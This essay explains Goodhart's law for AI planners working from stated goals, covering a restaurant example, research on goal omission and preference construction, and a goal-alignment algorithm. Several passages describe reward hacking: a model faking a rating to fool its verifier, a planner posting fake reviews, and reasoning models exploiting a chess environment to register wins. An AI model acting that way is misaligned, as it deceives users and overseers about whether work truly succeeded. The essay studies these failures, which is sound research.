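# Goodhart's law in planning from people's stated goals and constraints

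## What can go wrong when a planner takes a person's stated goals literally?

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, as exam marks are for learning. The law comes from economics, but it applies to any software that makes plans for people, because the software works from a person's description of the plan they want.

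A planner is software that searches possible plans for one that best meets a description. It can be a classical search program, such as a route finder, or a language model that books trips and fills shopping baskets. The description, called the specification, consists of goals, which are outcomes the person wants the plan to achieve or increase, and constraints, which are conditions any permissible plan must meet. Elicitation is any way of getting people to reveal their goals and constraints, such as asking questions, using checklists or getting their reactions to examples.

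Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, distinguish the search space, which is the set of plans the specification allows, from the acceptable plans, which are those the person would accept whether or not the specification allows them. In their example, a traveller asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would gladly take a lower-rated one at less than half the price. The traveller cannot say beforehand how low a rating they would accept, because that depends on which restaurants there are. Some parts of a request, such as the dates of a trip, are fixed. Most of the others are preferences stated as rules, and a planner treats both kinds alike.

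### An invented example

Suppose a diner asks a planner for the cheapest restaurant rated at least 3.8. The goal is a low price and the constraint is the rating. The diner cares about more than that, however. True utility means how good a plan is by everything the person cares about, stated or not, and for this diner it is:

true utility = 10 × rating − 0.5 × price in dollars − 0.4 × minutes of travel

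There are four restaurants to choose from.

| Restaurant | Rating | Price | Travel | Meets the rating constraint? | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.8 | $30 | 50 min | Yes | 3 |
| Q | 4.2 | $38 | 5 min | Yes | 21 |
| R | 3.5 | $14 | 5 min | No | 26 |
| S | 4.6 | $70 | 10 min | Yes | 7 |

R fails the cutoff, which leaves P, Q and S. The planner picks P because it is the cheapest of those. This follows the request exactly, but the diner ends up with the worst of the four restaurants.

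Two separate errors produce this result. One is that the request omits travel time, even though travel time lowers P's utility by 20 points. The search space therefore includes a bad plan, which the planner ranks first. If the diner added "no more than 15 minutes away", the planner would pick Q instead, for a utility of 21.

That is a large repair, but it still misses R because of the other error, the cutoff. The diner wrote the rating rule as though nothing could make up for a rating below 3.8. But in the formula, a tenth of a rating point is worth $2, or two and a half minutes of travel. Going from Q to R loses 7 points on rating and gains 12 on price. This is a trade-off, in which the person considers a gain on one attribute enough to make up for a loss on another. A deal-breaker is a condition whose violation no gain elsewhere can make up for, such as "No peanuts" from a diner with a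 severe allergy. The planner can't tell the two apart from the wording alone.

Zhang and colleagues let a specification express a trade-off as an alternative: rated at least 3.8, or at least 3.3 if meals average under $30. With that wording, the planner would pick R. But P would still be in the search space, and the planner would go back to it if R had no free table that evening. Correcting the cutoff doesn't correct the omission, or vice versa.

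The example also shows how little the plans a request allows can overlap with the plans a person would accept. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, a person accepts only plans that are at least as good, within a small tolerance, as the best plan the original request allows. Here that plan is Q, so the acceptable plans are Q and R, while the request allows P, Q and S. The request therefore allows one of the two acceptable plans (a recall of 1/2), and one of the three plans it allows is acceptable (a precision of 1/3). The planner could have chosen Q but didn't, because it could rank plans only by price.

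A real diner has no such formula to hand, and people often work out what they would accept only when they see the options.

### Goodhart's law in its two wordings

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He kept the wording in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). The law holds in banking because financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset (McIntyre, 2000). If a central bank steers by the quantity of one kind of asset, institutions can move their business into another, and the quantity no longer carries the information it used to.

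The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, stated the broader, popular version of Goodhart's law in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In an example from the EA Forum, a discussion site, a university promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, which gives researchers a reason to split one complete paper into three incomplete ones.

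The diner's request fits the popular wording of Goodhart's law easily and the 1975 wording less directly. The observed regularity is that cheap places with decent ratings have turned out well for the diner. It held among the places the diner had tried, most of them close to home, but the planner relied on it to search the whole city. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the law in a way that suits planning better than either wording: optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

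### Four mechanisms

In a post of 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that at least four different mechanisms lie behind Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) presents simple formal models of them. In these models, a regulator has a true goal G but cannot observe it directly, so the regulator uses a metric M and permits only the states in which M is at least some threshold c. The diner's "at least 3.8" is a rule of this type.

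**Regressional.** Here the metric equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting for a high metric then selects partly for real quality and partly for lucky noise. The table above treats a restaurant's rating as a plain fact about its food, but a rating is an average of strangers' opinions and some of it is luck. For normally distributed quality and noise, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected size of the letdown:

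expected quality = average + (score − average) × (variance of quality) ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Suppose the city's restaurants average 3.8 and noise accounts for half of the variance in ratings. The best guess for S, rated 4.6, is then a true quality of 4.2, and its utility falls from 7 to 3. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. A planner can at least predict it and mark down high scores, which is the remedy Demski and Garrabrant discuss. This removes the surprise but often leaves the choice unchanged, because the planner still has only the same ratings to go on.

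**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when strong selection pushes the choice into a region where the old relation between metric and goal no longer holds. This best describes what happened with P. Among Q, R and S, travel takes between 2 and 4 points off the utility, so a request that ignores it does little harm, but at P it takes off 20. Manheim and Garrabrant split this mechanism in two. In some cases, the person's model was always too simple, but the simplification only matters far from familiar cases, as with the diner. In others, the underlying process changes past some boundary. Their example is wind speed, which follows one relation to height within the lowest layer of the atmosphere and another above it.

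**Causal** failures happen when a metric is correlated with a goal but doesn't cause it, so forcing the metric up doesn't improve the goal. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. A planner that only picks from a list of restaurants can't fail in this way, because it changes nothing about them. But a planner with an account on the review site could post five-star reviews for a bad $10 café until its rating reached 3.8. The café would then be the cheapest place that met the constraint, but its food would be no better.

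In **adversarial** cases, other parties with their own goals respond to the metric. Once restaurants learn that booking software filters out ratings below 3.8, some will buy reviews, and others will move part of the price into a service charge that the planner does not count. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the incentive itself creates the adversary, such as the possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

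Hennessy and Goodhart model a version of the adversarial case in which a statistician publishes a scoring formula and people manipulate the features it measures. Suppose each unit of some feature adds β to the score, and faking a units costs (c/2)a². The person gains βa from faking and stops where the next unit costs as much as it brings in, at a = β/c. The score rises by β²/c. So the heavier the weight on a feature, the more of it people fake. A statistician who knows the costs can subtract the expected inflation from everyone's score. This makes the predictions right again, but people still bear the cost of manipulation that gains them nothing. In this version everyone inflates by the same amount, so the diner could still rank restaurants by stars but couldn't rely on a fixed cutoff. If every restaurant added 0.2 to its rating, "at least 3.8" would admit places that deserve 3.6.

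Demski and Garrabrant say that the mechanisms appear roughly in order as optimisation increases: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. Tests at low levels of optimisation are therefore a poor guide to what happens at higher ones. A planner that considers ten nearby restaurants may serve a diner well for months, then fail on the same request the first time it considers ten thousand.

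### Does the taxonomy stretch the law too far?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, argues that the regressional mechanism is not Goodhart's law, using the example of picking basketball players by height. Height is an imperfect guide to ability, so the tallest candidate will usually not be the best player. But if taller players are better on average, even among the tallest, then height is as good a measure after someone starts selecting on it as it was before. A definition wide enough to cover this case would cover every imperfect measurement. The post favors keeping the term for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. It accepts "adversarial" as a good category, but calls it extremely broad compared with the others and worth subdividing. Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant had already described the adversarial part as less clear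 than the others, and that his later work tried to subdivide it.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that pushing a metric higher can weaken its correlation with the goal and still improve the goal. They model the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy, both normally distributed, and consider only cases where the metric exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the correlation between metric and goal in the remaining cases shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the regularity collapses. Yet the expected value of the goal keeps rising, provided the goal varies more than the discrepancy does. If the two are independent and the goal has three times the variance, the expected goal is about three quarters of the threshold, however high the threshold goes. They call this outcome "benign". With other distributions, the goal can fall to its minimum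 as the metric rises.

For planning, the objection seems mostly right. Gao and colleagues make the related point that if this simple kind of regressional error were the only problem, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected true score. Such error explains why the chosen plan turns out worse than expected, but not why a planner would do worse by searching harder, as happens to the diner when the search reaches P.

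Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, drops the four categories and traces every Goodhart failure to a mistaken belief about causes. The mistake can be about which variables matter, how they combine, or how the random parts behave. The diner's missing travel time would be a mistake about which variables matter. This scheme is tidier and suits someone building a model of what a person wants, but the four mechanisms are more useful for working out what will go wrong as search gets stronger or as restaurants learn how the planner chooses.

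### Searching with a list and training on a list

So far, the planner has used the specified goals and constraints to search for a plan. They can also be used to train a model, where the same errors have different consequences.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a procedure gives the answer a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over many rounds, the model develops tendencies it did not start with. When the reward comes from a list, the list is often a rubric, which is a set of weighted criteria for grading an answer. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, decides whether the answer meets each constraint or criterion.

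Suppose a company trains a restaurant assistant this way, with points for a rating of at least 3.8 and further points for a low price. Over thousands of practice requests, the model could learn to prefer cheap, distant places in general, and it might recommend them even to a diner who never mentioned price. It could also learn to exploit the verifier. If the verifier takes the rating from the model's answer instead of the review site, the model can earn the points by writing "3.8" next to R's name. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that do not serve, or that damage, what its designers meant it to measure.

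When the error is in a specification, the diner can look at P, notice the fifty minutes and refuse, so only one search is wasted. An error in a training reward ends up in the model's weights, where no user can read it, and affects every later request until someone retrains the model.

Search can do harm even without any training, though, particularly when the planner acts before anyone reviews its plan. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess engine, but left unstated the usual constraint that they play by the rules. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

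Gao and colleagues compared search and training directly, by optimising the same proxy both ways. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model, a model that scores answers, play the part of the human and define the true score. They then trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used those as proxies. For search they used best-of-n: generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For training they used reinforcement learning. With both methods the true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The true score then followed

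- best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/2β, and any search beyond that point makes the answers worse. Reinforcement learning had to move the model much further to reach the same proxy score, but it peaked at a somewhat higher true score. Gao and colleagues put the decline down mainly to the extremal mechanism. Their setup leaves out one source of error, the gap between the labels people give and what they actually intend, and that gap is the diner's whole problem.

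Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied only the search side. They compared best-of-n to an auction, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The more candidates a planner scores, the more likely it is to pick a plan whose proxy score is far too high. They proved that under best-of-n the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. If the reward rises and then falls, there is a single best amount of search, which someone with some access to the true reward can look for.

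How far a planner should optimise a proxy depends on how much evidence the proxy rests on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied proxies built from M pairwise comparisons ("this answer is better than that one"), with a limit K on how far optimisation could go, measured by KL divergence. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Optimisation should therefore stop when K reaches about log M, and squaring the number of comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent. The theorem covers comparisons, so it does not apply directly to a diner's written request. Still, a request with one goal and one cutoff gives very little evidence of what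 someone wants from an evening out, and a planner that searches a whole city based on it is probably optimising too far.

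## How much of what they want do people leave out when asked?

The diner in the invented example forgot to mention travel time when asking for a single dinner. People also leave out a great deal when the decision is large and they are trying to be complete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a school or an internship, then checked how much they had missed. The researchers call these items objectives. Nearly all are goals, but a few, such as a company that sponsors work visas, would be constraints for some students.

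All three of their studies followed the same steps:

1. Students wrote down every goal they thought relevant to the decision.
2. They read a master list of about thirty possible goals and ticked each one that was relevant to them.
3. They matched their own list to the items they had ticked. One goal of their own could match several items, and several could match one.
4. They ranked or rated the importance of the ticked items.

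A ticked item with no match is a goal that the student recognised on sight but had not thought of unaided.

Study 1 had 62 usable participants, all MBA students, who imagined that they had yet to choose a school. On average, they listed 7.4 goals unaided and then ticked 13.6, including 7.6 they had not listed. Although all of them had recently made this decision in real life, 10% had missed the goal they later ranked first, and 71% had missed at least one of their top five. Students missed fewer of the goals that mattered most to them. They had missed 56% of everything they ticked, but about 40% of their top ten and 28% of their top five.

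Students who have just compared the two lists may overrate the goals they came up with themselves. In Study 2, therefore, 70 executive MBA students circled their ten most important goals and ranked them by e-mail a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. The share who had missed their top goal rose to 35%. The delay may explain some of the rise, but these students had also listed fewer goals (an average of 5.9). Within the top ten, the goals they had missed had an average rank of 5.8, and the goals they had listed themselves had an average rank of 5.1.

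Study 3 involved 28 students who were still looking for summer internships. They had a week to think about their goals, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still left out more than half of their goals. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the goals they had left out 6.8 and the ones they had named 7.4.

| Study | Decision | Students | Goals ticked | Of these, missed when unaided | Missed their top goal | Missed one of their top five |
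|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 | 10% | 71% |
| 2 | Executive MBA programme | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 | 35% | 79% |
| 3 | Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 | not measured | not measured |

Bond and colleagues also describe a case from business. In the mid-1990s, the disk-drive maker Seagate Technology was assembling a software company out of about a dozen firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about what the new company should achieve. He prompted them with topics such as customers, shareholders and their own careers, then sent them their lists to correct. The combined list had 39 specific goals. On average, each executive had named 14 of them (36%). Individual totals ranged from 8 to 23, and only one person had named more than half.

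When the managers saw the combined list, they agreed that it showed what the company wanted. But this is weaker evidence of forgetting than the student studies. A list pooled from 12 people will nearly always be longer than any one person's, none of them ticked the items individually, and someone who runs sales may reasonably leave service quality to a colleague. The case is better evidence that pooling lists turns up goals most individuals don't name.

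### Could the method have produced the gap?

The students may have missed goals because they didn't try very hard. Bond and colleagues reasoned that, if so, those who listed the fewest goals should have missed the most. In Study 1, the correlation between goals listed and goals missed was instead slightly positive (0.18, which could easily be chance). Nearly all the students also wrote down goals that did not make their own top ten, which suggests they made some effort. The correlation is a fairly weak test, because people who care about many things tend to both list more and miss more, which could hide the effect of laziness. Study 3 addresses the objection better because it gave people a week to think.

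A master list might also suggest goals people didn't have, or people might tick extra items to look thorough. The students were anonymous, so they had less reason to look thorough. As a direct check, the rating e-mail in Study 3 included a bogus goal, mentoring other employees, which nobody had mentioned and which was not on the master list. Students gave it 2.9, and they gave 4.7 to improving communication skills, a plausible goal that only five of them had ticked. They gave the missed goals 6.8, so they were not simply calling everything important. Reading an item may still have made it important to them, and some psychologists think preferences generally form this way.

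Overlapping items could also inflate the count. The internship list has separate entries for becoming more attractive to employers in general and for possibly getting a full-time offer from the same firm, which a student might regard as one wish. However, a student who wrote "get a good job" could match it to both entries and miss neither. Students matched items loosely, and one matched having multicultural coworkers to having opportunities to interact with senior managers. Bond and colleagues conclude that their figures probably understate the omissions. Loose matching probably does have that effect, but the fraction also depends on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The figure of "about half" comes from lists of around thirty items, and a coarser list would have given a smaller number.

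None of the studies measured whether omissions lead to worse decisions, as Bond and colleagues acknowledge. Omissions may do little harm when people decide for themselves. A student who forgets to list location will probably consider it when visiting the campus. A planner that works only from the list can't correct the omission this way, so the same omission should do more harm when someone delegates the decision.

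### Why goals go missing, and which prompts help

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, began by asking people why they had just left out some of their own goals. The 94 participants were students who had listed what mattered to them in buying a poster for their room and then ticked items on a list of 36. Of the 78 who gave a usable explanation, about 49% said they had thought too narrowly, focusing on a few aspects of the choice, and another 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough. People are partly guessing when they explain their own lapses, so these answers are more useful for forming hypotheses than for testing them.

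Bond and colleagues then looked for narrow thinking in the 2008 data. They divided each master list into four categories of similar goals and ranked the categories for each student by how many goals the student had thought of unaided. In Study 1, students had thought of an average of 2.60 goals in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. The researchers calculated that these averages would have been 1.84 and 1.36 if category had no effect on recall.

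That comparison is flawed, because picking out each student's best and worst categories afterwards creates a gap between them even when recall is random. Suppose a student ticks 14 goals, in categories of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and had thought of a random 6 of them. On average, the best category would contain 2.5 of the 6 and the worst 0.6. The students' real figures were very close to these, so the reanalysis is little evidence for or against narrow thinking.

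In the first experiment, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 goals for choosing a dissertation topic. They then added an average of 4.5 more on a page divided under headings, such as personal objectives after graduating. This increased the number of master-list goals they had thought of by about 30%. But there was no comparison group, so a second look might have helped even without the headings.

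In the second experiment, 158 MBA students had only one attempt at listing their goals, in one of three formats. Students with category headings listed more goals than those with a blank page (12.7 on average, against 9.2), but their lists were no more complete. The master list showed that both groups had missed an average of 7.9 goals. Students who started from four sample goals missed more, 10.8 on average. Memory researchers had already found that seeing part of a list can inhibit recall of the rest. The samples were also rather alike (school reputation, school ranking, faculty reputation and the quality of the core marketing teaching), and a more varied set might have done less harm. Still, a planner that opens with "for example, a central location or free breakfast" may lose more goals than it gains.

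In the third experiment, 295 students listed goals for an internship and then received one of six follow-up requests. Five of the six began by warning students that people typically list fewer than half of their significant goals at first, that the missing ones matter just as much, and that most people can find more with little extra effort.

| Follow-up request | Goals added | Students who added any |
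|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed (no warning) | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The first lists averaged 6.4 goals, so the warning alone lengthened them by over 40%. Students listed more goals when given higher targets. Category headings added little once students had read the warning, and the difference between 2.77 and 3.56 could be chance. Students rated the added goals about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), but they had just read that missing goals matter just as much, which may have influenced their ratings.

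These results support the low-effort objection more than the 2008 studies did. Many students could have listed more goals but stopped because they believed they had finished. An ordinary request to check the list did not change that belief, and four out of five students added nothing. However, the experiment counted how many goals students added, and the second experiment shows that a longer list can have just as many gaps.

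Bond and colleagues recommend that people first list their goals on their own, then try to roughly double the list, and only then look at a master list, if one exists. A planner could easily follow the same order. Most software would probably ask "Anything else?", which is the weakest of the six requests.

### Goals that appear during planning

Some goals and constraints don't exist yet when planning begins, so a better memory would not help people state them. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers about how they plan trips and nine travel agents about how they plan for clients. They trace constraints and preferences to three sources, which often overlap. Some come from the destination. One agent had clients who wanted to visit the Maldives but had only four days, and didn't realise how much of that time the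 flights would take. Others come from the travellers' own tastes and purposes.

The remaining source of unstated constraints is the plan itself. Once someone books a hotel, the other activities have to fit around its location, a constraint that nobody could have put in the original request. Preferences about balance across the whole trip emerge in a similar way. One traveller who had expressed a general interest in museums objected to an itinerary with four museum visits in three days, but he would have been unlikely to write "no more than two museums" beforehand.

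Sun and colleagues identify 11 things that people do with constraints and preferences while planning, from stating them outright to deliberately leaving a decision open until the trip. Several are ways of finding out what one wants. A traveller planning a trip to Japan came across a picture of red maple leaves and began looking for places where the autumn colour would still be visible on her dates. A parent who wanted child-friendly restaurants read complaints about noise in a review and ruled the place out, which turned a vague requirement into a definite one. The traveller going to Japan also said she had a sense of the kind of hotel she wanted but couldn't put it into keywords, so she preferred to browse until she recognised it.

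The travel agents seem to know that clients' lists are unreliable. They send out intake forms, which clients often ignore or leave incomplete, and then rely on conversation. One agent asks every new client about a memorable experience on a past trip. When some clients described a meal in Paris, she inferred that food should matter in the next plan, though they had not asked for it. When a client mentions "hiking", another agent asks whether they mean paved paths or dirt trails through the mountains. Agents also question impossible requests, which a planner will not do if it takes the specification as given.

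The travellers also tried two AI tools, Google's Gemini and the travel site Tripadvisor, for about half an hour each. This was in summer 2024, so their complaints about the software are weak evidence about current planners. One complaint, though, is less about the tool's quality than about when it narrows the options. Gemini's personalised suggestions left out a famous zoo, which one traveller found with an ordinary search. He said he would never have learned of it from the AI. If people discover what they want by looking around, a planner that narrows the options to fit their first request gives them fewer chances to do so.

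The interviews covered eight travellers from the researchers' own network, so they can't show how common any of this is. They do show that people can arrive at goals in ways the student studies could not have detected, because those students never looked at actual schools or internships during the experiment.

### Did they forget, or had they not decided?

A student who ticks "meet interesting people" may have wanted this all along and failed to recall it, or may have formed the preference on reading the item. The 2008 studies fit both explanations, but much of the psychology of choice favours the second. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), argues that when choices are important, complex or unfamiliar, people construct their preferences on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list" in the mind, and that how they are asked affects what they construct. Bettman, Luce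 and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that because mental capacity is limited, people often have no well-defined preference and build one with whatever strategy suits the task.

The best-known evidence is the preference reversal. In a study that Slovic ran with Sarah Lichtenstein on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, with a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
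- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, with a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

The safer bet and the long shot are both worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the same people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% priced the long shot higher. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% did the same. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the size of the prize and don't adjust far enough for the odds, while people choosing between bets give more weight to the odds.

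Economists tried hard to get rid of the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to avoid 13 possible flaws in the psychologists' work, but the reversals still occurred. Other researchers finally eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions few people face when planning a holiday.

Slovic also reports a study in which people compared two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in so that the programmes were equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. Similarly, a planner that has to work out how much money makes up for a lower restaurant rating may get one answer by asking for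 a figure and another by offering a choice between two restaurants.

Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that such influences are often important but thinks researchers have read too much into them. On his account, much of the evidence shows that people find it hard to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they fall back on whatever comparison is in front of them. They could still have real, lasting preferences that are hard to express. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, holds that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences. This narrows the dispute considerably, since someone who works out an answer afresh each time may still reach the same one.

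Forgetting probably explains much of why people leave out things that matter to them. The students who read only the warning added nearly three goals each without seeing any options or suggestions, so they must already have been able to recall those goals. The evidence seems to favor construction, where people form a preference only when asked, for how much each goal matters relative to the others. The invented diner made one mistake of each type. A good prompt would probably have brought travel time to mind, but the diner may never have decided what rating was the lowest they would accept at half the price.

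A "true" goal means something different in each account. If people forget, their true utility exists before anyone asks, and a specification is an incomplete copy that better elicitation can make more complete. If people construct their preferences, then for some trade-offs they have no preference to copy until they have seen the options. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) therefore compare measuring preferences to architecture rather than archaeology, and propose a "building code" to guard against faults in the process. On the second account, true utility would have to mean something like the judgement a person reaches after a fair look at the options. Two fair procedures might produce different judgements, and there may be no further fact about which one the planner should have satisfied.

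A planner that shows people options therefore also helps form the preferences they will use to judge its plans. Slovic, drawing on the philosopher Douglas MacLean, writes that a doctor who explains treatments to a patient similarly shapes what the patient wants, and has to do this consciously without dominating. A planner should take the same care over which restaurants it leaves out and the order in which it presents the rest.

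Even if people construct their preferences when asked, not every goal is negotiable. No reasonable way of asking would persuade a diner with a severe peanut allergy to accept peanuts, or make someone who hates long journeys want to travel fifty minutes to a mediocre restaurant. A planner that gets these wrong has made a mistake under either account. Which account is right matters most for finer trade-offs, where a different question could have changed the answer.

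## How do mistaken beliefs about the planner distort the goals people state?

Someone who knows exactly what they want may still leave out a goal because they expect the planner to meet it anyway. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, argue that this is a basic cause of bad specifications and that earlier research overlooked it. On their account, people choose a request by predicting what plan it will produce, based on their beliefs about what the planner can do and the situation it starts from. If those beliefs are wrong, a request they expected to produce a good plan can produce one they reject.

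The account builds on research into how AI systems can explain surprising decisions to people. In that research, the person and the system may differ in what they know about the task, how well they can reason about it, or what vocabulary they use. Explanations are meant to remove these mismatches, but Mechergui and Sreedharan use the mismatches to work out what the person was expecting.

### When a stated goal set is misaligned

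Classical planning is the simplest setting in which the problem arises. A classical planner describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false, such as "the ladder is beside the cupboard". An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before a robot can perform it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. For example, a robot can climb a ladder only if the ladder is in place, and afterwards the robot is no longer on the floor. The planner is given the facts that are true at the start and a goal set, the facts that must be true at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal set, and the best plan is the shortest.

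Mechergui and Sreedharan distinguish the robot's real actions and starting situation from what the person believes them to be, and the person's stated goals from the intended ones. They call a stated goal set misaligned if the robot could carry out some plan that achieves every stated goal but not every intended one.

Under this definition, a single bad plan makes a goal set misaligned, even if the planner would never choose it, so nearly every everyday request would fail. The definition also leaves out the person's beliefs, which matter only in explaining why the list is too short.

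### The tea example

In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, but the user wanted good tea. The user may have forgotten to mention quality, or may not have considered that the robot could use bad leaves.

Suppose the user also tells the robot how to make the tea by fetching the ladder, putting it next to the cupboard, climbing it and taking down the good leaves. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders, so it can't follow these instructions. It can still simulate them in the world as the user imagines it. At the end of the simulation, the tea is made from good leaves, the ladder is next to the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder.

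If the user's plan would give them everything they want, every intended goal is among the facts that are true at the end of the simulation. The intended goal set therefore lies somewhere between the stated goal (tea) and the full list of those facts. If the robot can make all of them true, even through different actions, it will satisfy the user without knowing which ones mattered. Here it can't, because it can't use the ladder, so it has to find out whether the user cares about the difference.

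Mechergui and Sreedharan say that having the robot ask "Is that all you want?" is bound to fail, because the gap between stated and intended goals reflects the user's beliefs about the task as well as their memory. A user who can't imagine tea without water would never think to specify that the tea must contain it, but they could easily answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea made without water.

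"Bound to fail" is too strong for goals that people have merely forgotten. A warning like the one that helped students extend their internship lists might well remind people of leaf quality, but it is much less likely to remind them of water, which they take for granted. For goals like that, the robot has to name the particular fact, and it needs a way to choose which facts to ask about.

### Choosing what to ask

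Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm works as follows:

1. Check whether the robot can achieve the stated goals. If it can't, report that no plan exists.
2. Simulate the user's plan in the user's version of the world and list the facts that are true at the end. If the robot can achieve all of them together, do so without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, put the unstated facts in order, with the most useful questions first.
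4. Ask whether the user wants the first fact on the list. If yes, add it to the goals, and stop if the robot can't achieve them all. If no, drop it, and check whether the robot can now achieve the stated goals, the confirmed ones and everything it has not yet asked about. If it can, carry out that plan.
5. Repeat until a plan is found, the goals prove impossible or the list runs out. In the last case, plan for the stated and confirmed goals.

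A question is useful if the answer is likely to settle whether the robot can satisfy the user. To estimate this, the algorithm needs a probability that the user wants each fact, which it gets from the effort in the user's plan. For a fact f, the probability is proportional to

e^(−β × |length of the user's plan − length of the shortest plan that achieves the stated goals and f|)

where both lengths refer to the user's version of the world, and β expresses how reliably people choose short plans. The idea is that people don't take extra steps for nothing. Suppose that the user knows about the poor leaves, so that in their version the robot could make tea in two steps: take the poor leaves and brew them. Their own plan has five. With β = 1, the final facts score as follows.

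| Fact at the end of the user's plan | Shortest plan that includes it | Extra steps left unexplained | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tea is made from good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot has used the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder is next to the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |

Either a wish for good leaves or a wish to see the robot climb a ladder would explain the whole plan. The robot can't tell which it is from effort alone, so it has to ask.

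The scoring also depends on the user knowing about the poor leaves. If they think the good leaves are the only ones in the house, they see five steps as the shortest way to make any tea. Every fact at the end of the plan then gets the same weight, so the scores don't help decide what to ask first. The theory puts most emphasis on this case, in which people leave a goal out because they see no alternative to it. Simulating the plan still limits the possible goals, but the effort in the plan doesn't narrow them further.

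The algorithm always finds a plan that satisfies the user if one exists, though it may have to ask about every fact on the list. Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that it is PSPACE-hard to decide whether such a plan can be found within a fixed number of questions. The task is therefore at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly. For the proof, they take an ordinary planning problem and add a person who wrongly believes the robot can achieve the whole goal with one action. That person's plan doesn't help the robot, which still has to solve the original problem. The proof therefore shows that the planning is hard, but not how hard it is to work out what someone wants.

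The experiments ran the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems, each with one goal deleted at random. The person's mistaken beliefs came from randomly removing preconditions and negative effects from the actions, so that the imagined robot could do more than the real one. In 13 of the problems, the real robot could achieve everything the person expected and asked nothing. In the other 12, it asked on average between 28% and 95% of the questions it could have asked. One problem took about 29 questions to handle one missing goal, far more than most people would put up with. Even in the tea example, where one question about the ladder would be enough, the algorithm averaged 4.2 questions over ten runs and once needed 8.

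### From goals to rewards

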